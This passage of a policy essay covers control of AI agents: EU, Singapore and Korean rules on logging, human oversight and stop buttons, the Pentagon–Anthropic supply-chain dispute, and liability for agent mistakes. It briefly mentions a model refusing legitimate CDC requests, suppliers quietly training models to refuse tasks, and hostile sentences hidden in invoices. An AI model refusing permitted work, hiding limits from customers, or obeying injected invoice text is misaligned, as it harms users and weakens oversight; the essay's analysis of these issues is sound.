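HubSpot's Breeze shows how responsibility gets divided. Customers build agents by filling in templates, and HubSpot's software chooses an OpenAI model automatically. Actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data change can run in the background without approval. HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with the agents, and the customers can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Their counts measure disclosure, so they can't show how many agents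 are unsafe, but an undocumented control is worth little more to a buyer than a missing one.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making these controls compulsory. It doesn't mention AI agents, but its definition of an AI system includes them because it covers software with varying levels of autonomy. The Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

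The strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. For these systems, the Act divides the work as follows:

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months | Keep any logs under its control for at least six months |
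| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it and override it | Assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Stopping | Include a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe halt; correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Suspend use if the system may present a serious risk, and inform the provider and the authorities |

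This division is sensible, because a stop button is of little use if nobody on duty is authorized to press it. But six months of logs is too little for frauds that surface a year or more later.

Probably none of these duties would apply to the purchasing agent, since approving suppliers' invoices is not a listed use. If its supplier checker began to rate the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers, that part would be covered, because assessing individual people's credit is on the list. An agent that ranked job applicants would be covered too.

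The manufacturer might also be a provider. If it bought a finished recruitment agent, the vendor would be the provider and the manufacturer the deployer. But the manufacturer would have both sets of duties if it built the agent itself from a general-purpose model and an open-source harness, or if it used a general office agent to screen applicants. Many companies that consider themselves only users of AI could be providers too.

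A company that builds such an agent needs help from its suppliers because it can't explain the limits of a model it can't inspect. The Act therefore requires a written agreement in which component suppliers promise the provider the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are largely exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. So an open-source harness could come without any promise of support, even though it runs the agent's loop and writes its log.

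The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Most systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents change often, so they may not stay exempt for long, but companies will argue over whether a new model or rewritten instructions count as a significant change.

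One duty has covered ordinary agents since August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. If the purchasing agent emails a supplier's sales staff, it should identify itself as AI. It need not reveal which agent it is or who authorised the order, so the duty requires much less than the identity checks a payment system needs.

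### Singapore's framework and rules elsewhere

Singapore published guidance specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the world's first framework to give businesses a comprehensive guide to deploying agents. Under the framework's four parts, an organisation should limit an agent's autonomy and access before deployment, make people accountable by deciding which actions need human approval, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and give users the information and training to use the agent responsibly.

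These recommendations closely match the purchasing agent's setup. The framework applies whether a company builds its agents or buys them, and it doesn't depend on a list of high-risk uses. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. So the manufacturer would get useful guidance for this agent in Singapore but few specific duties in the EU.

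South Korea's binding AI Basic Act took effect on the same day as Singapore's launch. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as energy, health care and hiring, must arrange human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. As in the EU, an agent that only pays invoices would probably fall outside the strictest rules.

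California's main law on advanced AI applies to model developers and, since January 2026, has required the largest to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. NIST's identity project will produce non-binding guidance, and Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act. A US company that deploys a purchasing agent is therefore subject mainly to general law on contracts, negligence, privacy and financial records.

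### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The EU's Act excludes military systems, and a US military contract led to the most serious legal conflict so far over how much power a supplier should keep. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security customers, under a contract that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

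The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little control Anthropic had over a model after delivering it to the Pentagon. Anthropic couldn't alter the model, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract.

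Anthropic had therefore supplied a trained model and a set of terms, while the Pentagon and its contractors controlled how the model ran. This contradicted a Pentagon memorandum that warned Anthropic might disable or alter the model during military operations. The government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin set aside one of the designations. She found that it didn't meet the legal definition, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

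The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law to cover the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

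Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". Katsas had already suggested a similar view at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as setting aside concern about a real-time kill switch because the Pentagon would have an unpredictable model even without one.

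The point about new versions is sound and applies well beyond the military. A customer with its own copy of a model is safe from a remote shutdown, but for a better model it depends on whatever the developer trains next. The customer's main protection is to test each version before accepting it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already did this, and Judge Lin noted that the government's record didn't explain why such tests would be insufficient. Tests would probably reveal that a new version refused a whole category of work. They might miss a change that appeared only in rare circumstances, but that is true of any developer's model.

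Anthropic differed in openly refusing to support two uses, which the majority thought made the danger concrete. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean subversive and deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract, because the word appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, similarly worries that ordinary licensing terms could now count as a security risk.

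The ruling could also encourage suppliers to hide their limits, because a supplier that writes them into a contract might be excluded, while one that quietly trains its model to refuse the same tasks might escape notice. Customers are better off with written limits because they can plan around them or buy something else.

The Pentagon's position also has merit. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its prohibitions. If that is accurate, a private company would have had to approve some uses while an operation was under way. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin's decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of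 critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

That is a strong argument for refusing Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker one for declaring the company a security risk, which also bars contractors from using its products in their Pentagon work. The legal question is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

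### The case for control by suppliers

A model developer can notice patterns across customers that no single customer could. One manufacturer might see a strange sentence hidden in an invoice, while the developer could find the same sentence in invoices sent to hundreds of its customers. The developer can then warn them, retrain the model or close the accounts of the people responsible. It also knows the model's weaknesses better than most buyers do. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that Claude couldn't yet do such work reliably, and its own testing gave it some basis for that judgement.

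But a developer's rules apply to customers whose needs it may not understand. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that anyone had intended it. A public health agency has obvious reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but the CDC couldn't adjust the control itself and had to wait for its supplier to do it.

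Market concentration makes such decisions more powerful. Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so one developer's outage, price rise or safety mistake can affect many products at once. Nine of the 30 explicitly let customers choose among model providers, which reduces dependence on any one developer. One advantage of concentration is that outside evaluators can learn a lot by studying a few models.

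The manufacturer could keep a second developer's model ready in case it loses access to the first. It would have to test the agent again after switching, because the new model would behave differently and might not pause over the same invoices. The $10,000 limit in the payment system would work as before.

Large suppliers also have conflicts of interest. Google and Microsoft sell models, cloud services, identity systems and tools for supervising agents. Buying everything from one of them is convenient, and the parts may work together better. But if the agent then makes a costly mistake, the company whose product may have failed also holds most of the evidence. The manufacturer should at least keep its payment log outside that company's systems.

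### The case for control by deployers

The deployer knows what it wants the agent to do, can set limits to suit that job, and usually loses the money when the agent makes a mistaken payment. If thousands of deployers each control their own agents, one bad decision also affects fewer people than a dominant supplier's mistake would.

This works well when the deployer is competent and suffers the consequences of its own mistakes. A small company may have neither a security team nor anyone who can write policy rules. Other deployers may be capable but want to do harm, as criminals who use AI agents for attacks do. Deployers also have less reason to be careful when somebody else bears the harm. A company that screens job applicants with an agent saves money even if the agent unfairly rejects some of them, and those applicants may never learn why. This is a good reason for the law to impose duties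 on deployers in hiring while leaving invoice approval mostly alone.

### The case for independent bodies

An outside tester can check claims that neither the supplier nor the deployer has much reason to question. It could attack a vendor's agent with hostile invoices and publish the results, or test whether the stop button also halts sub-agents.

Such testing is still rare. Staufer and colleagues found it documented for only three of the 30 agents: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex. The EU's Act will have only a limited effect on this, because providers will assess most systems in the listed uses themselves. Outside assessment will be required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need it.

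Independence is also hard to maintain. If the vendor chooses and pays the tester, the tester may fear losing the contract if it reports bad results. A public body avoids that pressure but may have political or military interests of its own. The Pentagon, for example, was both a customer of Anthropic and part of the government that penalised it. A regulator that buys no AI for the work in question, or a tester paid from a fee on the whole industry, would have fewer conflicts of interest.

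Outsiders are also too slow to approve individual actions. An auditor who visits once a year can't stop a payment before it goes out, and a test of last year's version may not apply to the current one. Outsiders are most useful when they check something stable and specific, such as whether the runtime can enforce a limit or whether the log contains every payment.

### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

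If the purchasing agent sends $8,400 to a criminal, the manufacturer will normally bear the loss at first. It can try to recover the money from the model developer or the runtime provider, but software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to roughly what the customer paid over the past year. If the harness is open source, the manufacturer may have nobody to claim from, because open-source licences usually disclaim all responsibility.

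The manufacturer can't escape claims from outsiders by blaming the agent. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. Several parties might therefore share the blame for one payment, and each would need records to show which of its controls had worked.

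The EU will soon make suppliers liable for more of the harm their products cause. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for injuries, damage to private property and loss of personal data without proving that the maker was negligent. The maker can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates it controls or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

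Under the directive, a company that can still change an agent after supplying it would be liable for the harm if a change made the agent dangerous. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so volunteers who publish a harness would not face such claims, but a company that builds the harness into a product it sells could. The directive also doesn't cover a business's purely financial losses, so the manufacturer would have to recover its $8,400 under a contract. That gives it a reason to negotiate the liability clause before it gives the agent access to the payment system.
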